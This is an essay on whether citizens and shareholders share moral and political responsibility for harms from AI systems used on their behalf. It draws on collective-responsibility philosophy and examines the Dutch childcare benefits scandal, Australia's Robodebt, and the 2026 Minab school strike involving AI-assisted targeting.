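# Whether the public shares responsibility for harms caused by AI used on its behalf

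## What it means to share responsibility for what a state or company does

The question is whether citizens share responsibility when an AI system that their government runs on their behalf harms someone. For example, a welfare office's fraud-detection software might wrongly mark families as cheats, leading the office to stop their benefits. The citizens did not build the software, and most of them have probably never heard of it. But they elected the government, their taxes paid for the software, and the minister may well have defended it as a way to protect taxpayers' money. Shareholders are in a similar position when their company sells or uses a harmful AI system, because they collect dividends but have no say in how the engineers design it.

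Most of the relevant concepts are much older than AI. Philosophers have long discussed "collective responsibility" for wars, massacres and corporate frauds. With AI, a machine may now make harmful decisions on the public's behalf that an official used to make, and unlike the official, it cannot answer for them.

### Blame, repair and prevention

Calling people responsible for a harm can mean at least three things. It can mean they are to blame, in the sense that the harm came about through some fault of their own and resentment or punishment would be fitting. It can mean they have a liability to repair, a duty to help make up for the harm, which can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Or it can mean they have a forward-looking responsibility, a duty to help prevent or end a harm, whoever caused it.

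The political philosopher Anna Stilz gives an everyday example of liability without blame. When one member of a print shop's staff is away, the others have to cover her work. They did nothing wrong and it would be odd to resent them for the absence, but the extra work is still theirs to do. Stilz calls this "task-responsibility". If the colleague is away because the others bullied her, they have the same work to do and are also at fault. If they refuse to cover for an absence they did not cause, they are to blame for refusing but not for the absence. Forward-looking responsibility can also extend beyond the staff. A customer who sees smoke coming out of a press ought to raise the alarm, even though she did not start the fire and owes the shop nothing.

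The print-shop example applies only partly to citizens. The staff accepted covering for one another as part of the job. Most people are born into their citizenship, so any responsibility they share as citizens needs a basis other than an employment contract.

Other writers divide responsibility differently. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing causal responsibility, the responsibilities that come with a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Causal responsibility is the least demanding, since a person or event need only be one cause among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Collective Responsibility* (2005) treats both repairing a harm and preventing its recurrence as forward-looking. There is good reason to separate the two in the case of AI. If the government has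 already switched a system off, there may be nothing left to prevent but still a great deal of harm to compensate. While a system is running, citizens might have a duty to object to it whether or not they owe its victims money.

The difference between blame and liability was a political issue in Germany in the summer of 1945, when posters with photographs from the Belsen concentration camp declared passersby guilty. Karl Jaspers replied in *The Question of German Guilt* by distinguishing four kinds of guilt. Courts judge and punish criminal guilt. Moral guilt, which covers deeds done under orders, is a matter for one's own conscience and one's friends. Metaphysical guilt is the guilt of having stayed alive while others were murdered nearby, and Jaspers leaves it to God to judge. Political guilt falls on all the citizens of a state, including those who opposed the regime, and requires reparation.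 Jaspers therefore thought it reasonable to hold all Germans liable for what their state had done, but nonsense to charge a whole people with a crime.

Hannah Arendt (1987), in *Collective Responsibility*, drew nearly the same line but would not use the word "guilt" for the political kind. People can be responsible for things they have not done, she wrote, but guilt is strictly personal. She thought that the post-war cry "We are all guilty" had mostly helped the people who really were: "Where all are guilty, nobody is." Responsibility of the political kind has two conditions in Arendt's account, which Herzog, in *Hannah Arendt's Concept of Responsibility*, sets out. The person did not do the thing in question, and the reason for holding her responsible is her membership in a group that no voluntary act of hers can dissolve. Herzog illustrates this with an election. Someone who voted for the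 government and a neighbour who voted against it are equally responsible for its policy afterwards, because it is now the policy of their community. The only people wholly free of such responsibility, for Arendt, are the stateless, who have lost their place in any political community. (Her condition about membership fits shareholders badly, since they can sell.)

Neither Jaspers nor Arendt does much to explain why a citizen *ought* to pay. Jaspers leaves political liability after a lost war largely to the victor's decision, and Arendt says that the course of events may make us bear the consequences of deeds that are not ours. On Herzog's reading, Arendt's political responsibility has no moral content. This may accurately describe what happens to the citizens of defeated states, but someone who thinks the public owes compensation for a harmful AI system needs an argument that it is fair to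 make the public pay.

### States and companies as agents

Many philosophers hold that a state or company itself, and not just the people who work for it, can be to blame. An organization has settled ways of making decisions, such as a cabinet, a board, a budget process, and rules about who may sign what. These let it form aims, act on them, and change course in response to criticism. Philosophers call this kind of organization a group agent.

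David Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, gives the example of Britain's infected blood scandal. The National Health Service treated thousands of patients with contaminated blood products although the risk of infection was known and significant, and the public inquiry's final report in 2024 found that the state had covered the matter up. Many doctors, managers and politicians made mistakes, but each person's share of the blame could be rather small, because of the pressures of the system or because they understood only part of what was going on. Their individual blame could add up to much less than the catastrophe seems to call for. Storrs-Fox argues that the British state was fully culpable even if no single person was.

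A collection of people is not a group agent just because they have something in common. Storrs-Fox points out that a company's left-handed employees have no goals as a group and never act as one. The state is plausibly a group agent, but the public looks more like the left-handers, because it consists of millions of people who mostly never coordinate except through the state. If that is right, it takes a separate argument to get from blaming the state to blaming the public.

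Some philosophers reject group blame altogether. In 1948, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility barbarous because only individuals can be guilty. Matthew Baddorf argued in 2017 that groups are the wrong sort of thing to hold accountable, because anything with a mind must be conscious and groups are not. On the other side, David Cooper observed that a club or a nation stays the same while its members come and go, so a statement about it cannot be a statement about particular people. Peter French added that only a group can do some things, such as disband or elect a president. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a weakness in these replies, which is that they start from how people talk, and Cooper himself admits that such talk may be misguided.

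The dispute probably matters less here than it does in general philosophy. Porter and colleagues hold that institutions bear moral responsibility, but only because the people inside them do, and this modest position is enough to make sense of a complaint against a ministry. Even someone who agrees with Lewis can accept that a state should pay damages, because the law treats institutions as legal persons that can have duties and be liable, whether or not they have minds.

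### Why a state's debts become its citizens' problem

Even if the state is to blame, it cannot go to prison, and nearly all its money comes from the people it governs. When Britain compensates the victims of infected blood, it uses money from taxpayers, some of whom were not alive when the patients got their transfusions. Similarly, a large fine on Boeing for deceiving the aviation regulator about its 737 MAX takes money that would otherwise belong to shareholders, and some of it may be recovered through lower wages or higher prices.

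The distribution problem arises because holding a group responsible burdens its members. Some principle has to connect the members to what the group did, or they bear the burden merely because they are within reach.

A familiar objection to collective responsibility, raised by the philosopher Stephen Sverdlik in 1987, is that it is unfair to blame people for a result they did not intend. The print-shop example weakens this objection, because we can ask taxpayers for money without blaming them. But a weaker version still applies, since taking money from people who are not at fault also requires a reason.

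To show that a state's citizens should pay for the harm it causes before anyone else does, one has to point to something in their relation to the state. It seems right that someone always bears the loss, and that the victims will if the citizens do not. This is a strong reason not to leave the loss with the victims, but it does not show that these citizens in particular should pay, because a richer country next door could pay just as well.

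### What "on the public's behalf" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that "on the public's behalf" covers several different relations. If parliament passes a law that lets the police scan crowds with face recognition, and the police keep within it, they act for the public under a legal mandate. If a city hospital buys the same software to control its doors, there may be no law on the subject, but the public paid for it. If a private company scans photographs from the internet and sells the results to shops, saying that this makes the streets safer, the public gave no mandate or money, and the only link is a claimed benefit. If a minister announces that the people want face recognition, but no law permits it and the gains go to a contractor, the system runs only in the public's name.

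Real systems usually combine some of legal authority, public funding, public approval and public benefit, but one can be present without another. A fraud detector can have a sound legal basis and public funding without benefiting the public, because it costs more than it recovers. A secret surveillance programme may make people safer even though they had no chance to approve it.

Sharing responsibility has a narrower and somewhat clearer meaning for shareholders. Company law gives directors the power to run the business, and investors put in money because they expect a profit. The meaning is less clear when a company works for the government, because it then acts for both its shareholders and the public.

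### Where AI makes it harder

A responsibility gap arises when an AI system causes harm and no person seems to have had enough control or foresight to deserve blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026).

When a car crashes because the factory fitted the brakes badly, the manufacturer may be at fault, and when the car works as specified, the driver is responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) uses this comparison to show that an autonomous system may have no driver to hold responsible. The people who built the system are also less certain than a car maker about what their product will do because, as Porter and colleagues explain, machine learning lets a system reach its goal without explicit instructions for doing so. There are usually a great many of these people, in several organizations, and it is hard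 to say fairly who contributed what.

Philosophers disagree about how bad this is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls one camp fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, and the other deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. Isaac Taylor examined another proposal, that a group can be responsible where no individual is, in a paper for Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022). If this proposal works, the state could be responsible for the welfare software even though no official could be. Storrs-Fox thinks it can work, but only if human members play an appropriate role in bringing about the action, because a group is culpable only where it could apply its understanding of right and wrong.

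Blaming the software itself is not a promising option at present. No legal system treats an AI system as a person, and most philosophers deny that current systems are moral agents. *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, by the philosopher Christian List, however, compares AI systems with companies, as non-human agents that pursue goals, and tentatively defends the view that both could bear responsibility under certain conditions. But even if a welfare office's software could bear responsibility, it would have no assets to compensate the families.

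A gap in blame need not be a gap in liability, though. The families need their money back just as much if nobody could have foreseen the error, and the print-shop staff have to cover for their colleague although the absence is no one's fault. So a responsibility gap could actually make the public's position *more* important, since with no culprit to pursue, the victims have to look to people who are liable without being to blame. Whether citizens are among those people depends on what connects them to the system. There are four main candidates, each with a version for shareholders:

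- Authorization: the state acts on its citizens' authority, so they must own up to what it does.
- Through participation, they do their part, by paying taxes or voting for instance, in something that they and the state do together.
- They may benefit from the harmful system, and on this view those who gain from a wrong owe its victims something even if they are innocent of it.
- Last, they may be involved in unjust social processes, in which many people acting within accepted rules produce a harm that has no single author, and Buddeberg, in *Shared responsibility for the use of AI*, draws on this idea, which comes from the political theorist Iris Marion Young.

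## Three government systems that did harm, and the decisions behind them

How far these ideas apply to a real system depends on who decided what, and on how much of it the public could see. Several decisions usually lie between a voter and a family that loses its benefits. A parliament passes a law, a minister sets a policy under it, an agency runs software that a company may have supplied, and an official often has to act on the output. Official inquiries have revealed most of these decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme. Much less is certain about the American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026, because the Pentagon has not released its own investigation.

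### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands gives working parents an allowance for day care. The Tax Administration pays it in advance, based on the parents' own estimate of their income and childcare hours, and adjusts the amount after the year ends. The allowance covers almost the whole bill for the lowest earners, so a parent who has to repay a year's allowance can easily owe more than ten thousand euros.

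Parliament passed the governing law in 2005. The tax office interpreted it to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the bill had to return the whole year's allowance, even if only a few hundred euros were missing. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld that interpretation for years. In October 2019 it reversed itself and ruled that the office could have asked for a smaller sum all along.

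The government faced public pressure to be strict. In 2013 television reporters showed how gangs had briefly brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands, registered them at an address and claimed benefits in their names. Members of parliament from most parties demanded a harder line, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a new committee of ministers on fraud. But no party asked voters whether a computer should score claims for risk, and the tax office began the scoring without waiting for a new law.

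The office began using its "risk classification model" in the same year. Staff had trained it on earlier claims they had marked as correct or incorrect, so that it would learn which features went with incorrect ones. The model scored each new claim, and every month an official manually checked the claims with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International called the system a black box because the official could see that a score was high but got no explanation of why. The model was also self-learning, meaning that it adjusted to new results without anyone reprogramming it. If officials check more claims from one group, they will find more mistakes in that group, and feeding those mistakes back into the training data can raise the group's scores further.

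One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Another was income, and people on low incomes tended to get higher scores, perhaps partly because they claimed the largest amounts. Foreigners who live in the country lawfully can receive the allowance, so the office needed to know an applicant's right of residence but not her nationality as such. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that officials had looked at nationality when they investigated organized fraud. In 2018, the office still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier.

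The damage came from what officials did after a high score led them to pick out a family. They asked for years of invoices and contracts, often stopped the payments while they waited, and reclaimed everything if a paper was missing. If they decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused the parent an ordinary payment plan. Families lost their homes and jobs, and many marriages broke up. The authorities took well over a thousand children of affected parents into care, although nobody has shown how many were taken because of the debts.

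Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and by 2025 the government had recognized more than 40,000 as victims. These totals include families whose files came from tips or from investigations of whole childcare agencies, so they do not measure the harm done by the model alone. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a family the model had never flagged could still lose everything. Under a milder rule, a biased score would have meant some paperwork for most people.

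Several people inside the government knew early that something was wrong. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax office, advised in a memo that the office had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow this advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, so attentive citizens could have known about the harsh treatment from then on. The model was much harder to find out about. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions and got incomplete answers, and some parents who asked for their own files received pages of blacked-out text.

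A committee of members of parliament questioned the ministers and officials in public. Its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed the cabinet and the tax office, but also parliament for making such a rigid law and the administrative judges for upholding it. An earlier committee, led by former minister Piet Hein Donner, had found "institutional bias" in the tax office's investigations, and in 2022 the government admitted that institutional racism had occurred there. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and two months later voters again made Rutte's party the largest in parliament.

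Most of the victims could vote, since many were Dutch citizens with a second nationality or a migrant background. But the citizenship input pointed the tax office towards residents without Dutch citizenship, who cannot vote in national elections.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services reclaimed welfare payments through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The scheme used simple automation without machine learning. Its software divided the yearly pay that a person's employer had reported to the tax office by 26, then compared this fortnightly average with the income the person had declared to the welfare agency, Centrelink, for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, the software calculated a debt.

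Suppose a student works full time from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, earning 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and claiming no benefits. From January to June she studies, earns nothing, truthfully declares nothing, and receives a student allowance. Her pay for the year is 26,000 dollars, which averages 1,000 dollars over 26 fortnights. The software would therefore treat her as if she had hidden 1,000 dollars of earnings in each of the 13 fortnights she studied, and would bill her for allowance she was entitled to. Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and people who move on and off benefits are unlikely to do so.

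Australian law calculates most of these benefits fortnight by fortnight, so a yearly average could not prove that anyone owed anything. The department instead made recipients disprove the debt by explaining the discrepancy online, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not or could not, the department relied on the average and often added a ten per cent penalty. Some people who had moved never saw the letter and first heard of their debt from a private collection agency. Officials had occasionally used averages before, but they had normally asked the employer for details. Dropping that step let the department go from about 20,000 checks a year to about 20,000 a week.

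A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, traced the decisions in its July 2023 report. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. In February 2015, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, in a brief that the plan might need a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards said no change was needed. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had changed. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejects the finding.

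Parliament never voted on a bill that allowed averaging. The government announced the scheme in the May 2015 budget as a way to ensure welfare recipients got only what they were entitled to. Members of parliament and voters could learn from this that the department meant to recover more money, but not that government lawyers doubted the method. The department ran the calculation itself, so no supplier shared the blame for it, although private collectors chased many of the debts.

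By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about people with false debts, and volunteers were collecting hundreds more on the website #NotMyDebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticized the scheme in April 2017 but left open whether it was lawful, and Holmes later found that the two departments had set out to mislead his office on that point. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled several times in 2017 that an average could not establish a debt. The tribunal does not publish decisions at that level. An appeal would have led to a more public hearing, but the department did not appeal and carried on as before. In 2018 a private law firm also told the Department of Social Services that averaging was probably unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft. The government gave up only in November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court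 case brought by Deanna Amato, a local government worker from Melbourne.

By then the government had claimed more than 1.7 billion dollars in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. Holmes heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the agency pursued them for money. She called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal."

Robodebt is useful for discussing AI because its harms cannot be excused by a responsibility gap. Anyone who could do long division could understand how the software worked, and the officials in charge held written advice that the scheme was unlawful. It still ran for more than four years, for reasons to do with secrecy, the burden of proof, and the removal of the employee who used to phone the employer. A government can combine all of these with a machine-learning system just as easily. The case also suggests that understandable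 software is not enough to keep the public informed, because the public still lacked the legal advice.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Unlike the Dutch and Australian victims, who were harmed by the government of the country they lived in, the victims in Minab lived in a country that the United States had just begun to bomb. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. The staff had heard about the war a little earlier and were calling parents to fetch their children. A teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers recalled that the second missile came less than a minute after the first. Airwars (2026), an organization that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, including 123 children, none older than 13. The county prosecutor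 reported 156 dead, including 120 children.

The American government has not formally accepted responsibility. In March President Donald Trump told reporters that he thought Iran had done it, but the evidence points to the United States. Images show a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, coming down on buildings next to the school, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, and an Associated Press investigation concluded that at least one American missile struck the school itself. In September a fact-finding mission of independent experts appointed by the United Nations Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the school was the intended point of impact,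 ruling out both a stray missile and spillover from an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The State Department replied that it gives the mission's findings no credibility.

Experts believe a person put the school on the target list. American databases had recorded the site as a military facility for years, although by 2017 walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that one analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir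 AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the site had stayed on the target list for years after that warning.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development software also contained more general warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking, and that senior officers had passed over them for "expediency". The Washington Post's sources, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in March, said that officials had mistaken the building for an arms depot. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the UN mission's different explanation, that the Americans had intelligence about a senior commander at the site and did not verify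 it properly. Officials who spoke to the press in the other accounts do not mention a commander. Both mistakes may have occurred, but nobody outside the Pentagon can check.

AI was involved through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and rank targets. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some users at Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, expected the system to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. The officials listed overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated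 satellite imagery.

This evidence doesn't establish that AI caused the strike. The false label was in the databases long before anyone loaded them into Maven, and the officials criticized people for trusting the software to do a check that it may never have been built to do. A slower team might also have struck the school, because earlier teams had repeatedly confirmed the site as a target, but it might have had time to check a map. The officials spoke anonymously about a review that the public cannot read, so even the claim of overreliance is less well supported than the findings of the Dutch committee or the Australian commission.

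A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, however, Palantir added features that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and they have reportedly caught some anomalies already. So an automatic check of this kind was feasible, but it is not known whether it would have caught this mistake, since the 2019 note was in a separate system.

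Anthropic's language model, Claude, also worked with Maven at the time. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest, and that investigators had looked into whether any AI model was to blame. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If Amodei really does not know, then a supplier can be unable to tell what its product contributed to a killing, and citizens are even less able to tell.

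Amodei's view of who decides matches American doctrine. As The Decoder explains, military commanders choose whether to strike a target, and they have to distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Other people's decisions created the conditions under which they did so on 28 February. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Hegseth had promised an "AI-first" strategy in January. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to recheck any of them. Over several years, the Defense Department had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

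Larry Lewis, who used to advise the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies what the military already does. He thought checking the answer afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. The UN mission found that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, because the Americans knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. In its view, this made the attack a war crime.

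The president ordered the war and Congress did not vote for it. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), an openly critical article, calls the launch illegal for that reason. Presidents of both parties have ordered attacks without a vote, citing their constitutional role as commander in chief, and the domestic legal question remains unsettled. But within days of the first strikes, the UN mission declared that the American and Israeli attacks were contrary to the UN Charter, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported. Voters had elected Trump in 2024, more than a year before the attack.

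The public has had to rely on leaks since the strike. In a reconstruction that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published in July, an official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost at once that it had hit the site of the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly. Lawmakers cited by the broadcaster KEYT said that the officer in charge of the review submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it. Members of Congress demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg learned that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold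 Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The Pentagon had still not published it on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

Americans who voted in November could therefore have read a good deal about Minab, including the claims about Maven, but they had no official account to check it against. They also could not have known in advance what would happen there. The use of AI for targeting was public policy, and Hegseth advertised it, but the target list was secret, as in any war.

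### How the chains compare

In these cases, the people with the least political influence over a system suffered most from it. This was especially true in Minab, where neither the children nor their parents could have voted for or against anyone involved.

| | Legal mandate | Public knowledge | Did the victims have a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | A law of 2005 and years of court rulings supported full repayment; the use of nationality in the model was unlawful | Parents' complaints were public by 2017; the model and the internal legal warning came to light years later | Dutch citizens did; foreign residents had none in national elections |
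| Robodebt | None for debts that rested on averaging alone; cabinet approved the scheme on misleading advice | False debts were in the news by early 2017; the legal advice stayed secret | Most did, as Australian citizens |
| Minab | The president ordered the war without a vote in Congress; the UN mission found it contrary to the UN Charter | The use of AI for targeting was public; the target list was secret, and the Pentagon's report is unpublished | No |

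## Whether voters authorize what their state does with AI

Nobody asked Dutch, Australian or American voters to approve the software in these cases. They elected people who approved it, or who appointed the people who did. In an old line of thought in political philosophy, that is nearly enough to count as authorization, because a state's acts bind its citizens roughly as a contract signed by a lawyer binds her client.

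### Hobbes and Parrish

Thomas Hobbes explained political authorization in *Leviathan* (1651) using terms from the theatre. An actor speaks or acts for someone else, and the author is the person on whose authority he does it. If a landowner sends a steward to buy a horse, the steward is the actor, and the landowner, as the author, owes the price. Hobbes then imagined people without a government, all in danger because each judges for himself who threatens him. In his account, they escape this danger by agreeing to let one person or assembly judge for everybody, and each authorizes whatever that sovereign does. The agreement also binds someone who voted for a different sovereign, because by joining the gathering he tacitly agreed to follow the majority.

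Hobbes mainly wanted to stop subjects from complaining. He argued that a subject who accuses the sovereign of injuring him accuses himself, because he authorized the act. On this view, the Dutch parents who lost their homes authorized their own ruin, so anyone who wants to use Hobbes on behalf of a state's victims has to drop this part of his argument. Hobbes also accepted that people can authorize a representative for limited purposes, and that they are then responsible only for what they authorized. But he thought a sovereign needed unlimited authority to keep the peace. His modern followers mostly disagree, and much of the dispute among them is over where the limit lies.

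John Parrish revived the idea in 2009 to work out what Americans owed for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Huseby's *How Should Citizens' Collective Liability for State Action be Grounded?* sets out the steps. Nearly everyone needs collective defence, law enforcement, economic coordination and basic services, and only a state can provide them. Anyone who needs these things therefore counts, morally speaking, as authorizing the state's existence. That makes the citizen a principal and the state her agent, and a principal has at least a provisional obligation to take responsibility for what her agent does. The authorization is general, so a government doesn't need a new one before each war.

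Parrish exempts citizens from responsibility only for "the most extreme and obviously bogus" claims to act for them. On this view, Americans who opposed the Iraq war owe less than those who supported it, but they still owe something, and they could free themselves completely only by breaking with the state for good. A foreigner who supported the war but whose own government stayed out owes nothing on this basis.

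The weak step in this argument is the inference that people authorize a state because they need one. A hospital is right to operate on an unconscious patient who needs surgery, but the patient has not authorized the operation. If the surgeon injures a nurse during it, nobody would hold the patient responsible.

### Stilz's argument from reasons

Anna Stilz tried to fill this gap in a 2011 article with the same title as Parrish's, *Collective Responsibility and the State*. She grants that almost nobody has consented to the state they live in, and asks what reasons people have to accept their state.

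Stilz starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that each person has an equal right to freedom, meaning independence from other people's arbitrary will. But people disagree about what this right requires in practice, for instance where one person's land ends or what counts as a threat. If everyone interprets and enforces the right for herself, nobody's freedom is secure. Huseby compares the situation to a football match in which both teams accept the offside rule but still need a referee to say who is offside. They are better off with a referee who sometimes gets it wrong than with none. So each person has good reason to accept the judgments of a state that credibly interprets everyone's rights, and Stilz holds that anyone with this reason "necessarily" authorizes the state, whether or not she agreed to join it. On her view, when the state acts on its judgment, it exercises that person's rights on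 her behalf, and she is liable for the results.

This applies only to what Stilz calls a democratic legal state. Such a state must guarantee its citizens personal inviolability, basic subsistence, and freedom of belief and expression, treat them equally in its system of private rights, and give them a democratic voice and vote. The Netherlands, Australia and the United States all meet these conditions, or come close enough that few people would deny that they qualify.

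She compares the citizen to a ward whose property a guardian manages. The ward did not choose the guardian, but his actions within his mandate still bind her. If he leases out her farm and the tenant wins a claim over a leaking roof, for example, her estate pays. If he gambles her inheritance away, he has gone outside his mandate, and the debts are his own.

On Stilz's view, dissent makes no difference to a citizen's liability, because her authorization never depended on agreeing with what the state did. An Australian who wrote to her member of parliament every month about Robodebt would owe the same share as a neighbour who had never heard of it. Stilz makes an exception for people whose rights the state itself denied. She argues that Black Americans under segregation were victims of state policy, not its authors, so they owe nothing for it, while the white citizens whose rights the state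 protected are liable.

The exception is harder to apply to the Dutch parents. Many of them had the vote, free speech and access to the courts, so they were excluded far less completely than Black people in Mississippi were in 1950. In the spirit of Stilz's view, one could release them from liability for the childcare scandal but still hold them liable, like everyone else, for wrongs the state does to other people.

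In this article Stilz derives only liability to repair, not blame, so a Dutch voter who didn't know that the tax office scored claims owes a share of the repair without being at fault. In *Are citizens culpable for state action?*, Stilz (2023) goes further and argues that most citizens of a representative democracy are to blame for its wrongs, because they gave representatives power to act for them and then failed to oversee them properly or to dissent from the particular wrongful decisions. She concludes that they owe more than compensation and should especially foster a public attitude of repair towards the victims.

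The two arguments apply to different people. Someone who fought against Robodebt from the start is liable on the 2011 argument, but presumably blameless on the 2023 one. The 2023 argument also depends much more on what people could find out, because a voter can hardly dissent from a risk model whose existence the government has not disclosed.

Stilz also worries that if citizens never have to pay their state's debts, they can set up a powerful institution and escape the consequences of whatever it does, which turns states into "responsibility-laundering machines". The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, in *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, replies that a careless theory of liability could turn states into "scapegoating machines" that make people pay for things they are not responsible for. Stilz told him that she had meant the point as a reason to look for grounds of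 liability, not as a ground itself. Huseby thinks it is a ground, because if the prospect of paying makes citizens keep their state in check, that is a good reason to make them pay rather than equally wealthy foreigners.

But the bill only has this effect if citizens notice it and can act on it. Each taxpayer's share of even a very large compensation scheme is small, and it arrives years after the harm. The incentive is weaker still for secret systems, because people can't vote against a system they don't know about. The bill might have more effect on parties and newspapers, which do notice bills in the billions of euros.

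### The protection agency

One of Steinhoff's two main objections to Stilz is that authorization is redundant in her theory, which already includes a moral duty to obey the law in a democratic legal state. That duty requires citizens to pay if parliament taxes them to compensate someone, whether or not the state ever harmed that person, and not to pay if parliament forbids it. Authorization could matter only where the state leaves the choice to its citizens.

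Stilz answered that citizens must comply with a reparations scheme if the state sets one up, and otherwise have a duty to campaign for one, or perhaps to pay on their own initiative. Steinhoff says Stilz does not address how anyone who must obey the law could have a duty to pay when the state prohibits payment.

The two sides seem to be talking about different duties. Steinhoff is right that a Dutch taxpayer has to pay her taxes whatever the government spends them on. But members of parliament need a reason to put the cost on taxpayers, and taxpayers' duty to obey is not a reason. Authorization, if it works, could provide one. Steinhoff's hard case is also a practical one after Minab, because American sanctions already restrict sending money to Iran. Americans can still campaign for compensation, so the duty to press for a scheme could survive a ban on private payments.

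Steinhoff also objects to the idea that having a good reason to accept someone's protection amounts to authorizing it. He imagines a Philosopher's Protection Agency that enrols him over his loud objections and collects fees from him under threat of punishment. It protects him better than the police do, and if he reflected calmly he would have to admit that he would be dead without it. The agency reasonably but mistakenly concludes that his neighbour has bought a gun to kill him, and takes the gun away. If the neighbour asks Steinhoff for compensation, he can surely answer that the agency may have acted in his interest but did not act on his authority. The agency also directs him to carry a gun, and it would be absurd to say he had to obey. Yet Stilz's principle, as Steinhoff reconstructs it, implies that he must both compensate the neighbour and obey the agency.

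He does not think elections change this, just as it would not matter if the agency let its clients choose its director. A restaurant owner who could vote on which mafia boss extorts protection money from him would be choosing the lesser evil without authorizing the extortion.

Stilz replied that her view rests on a moral duty, not on self-interest. She argues that we ought to comply with a democratic legal state because only a shared system of legitimate law lets us respect *other people's* freedom adequately. Steinhoff responds by imagining a second agency, one that stops him from violating his duties to foreigners. This agency too might rob his neighbour by an honest mistake, and he sees no more reason to pay for that than in the case of the first agency.

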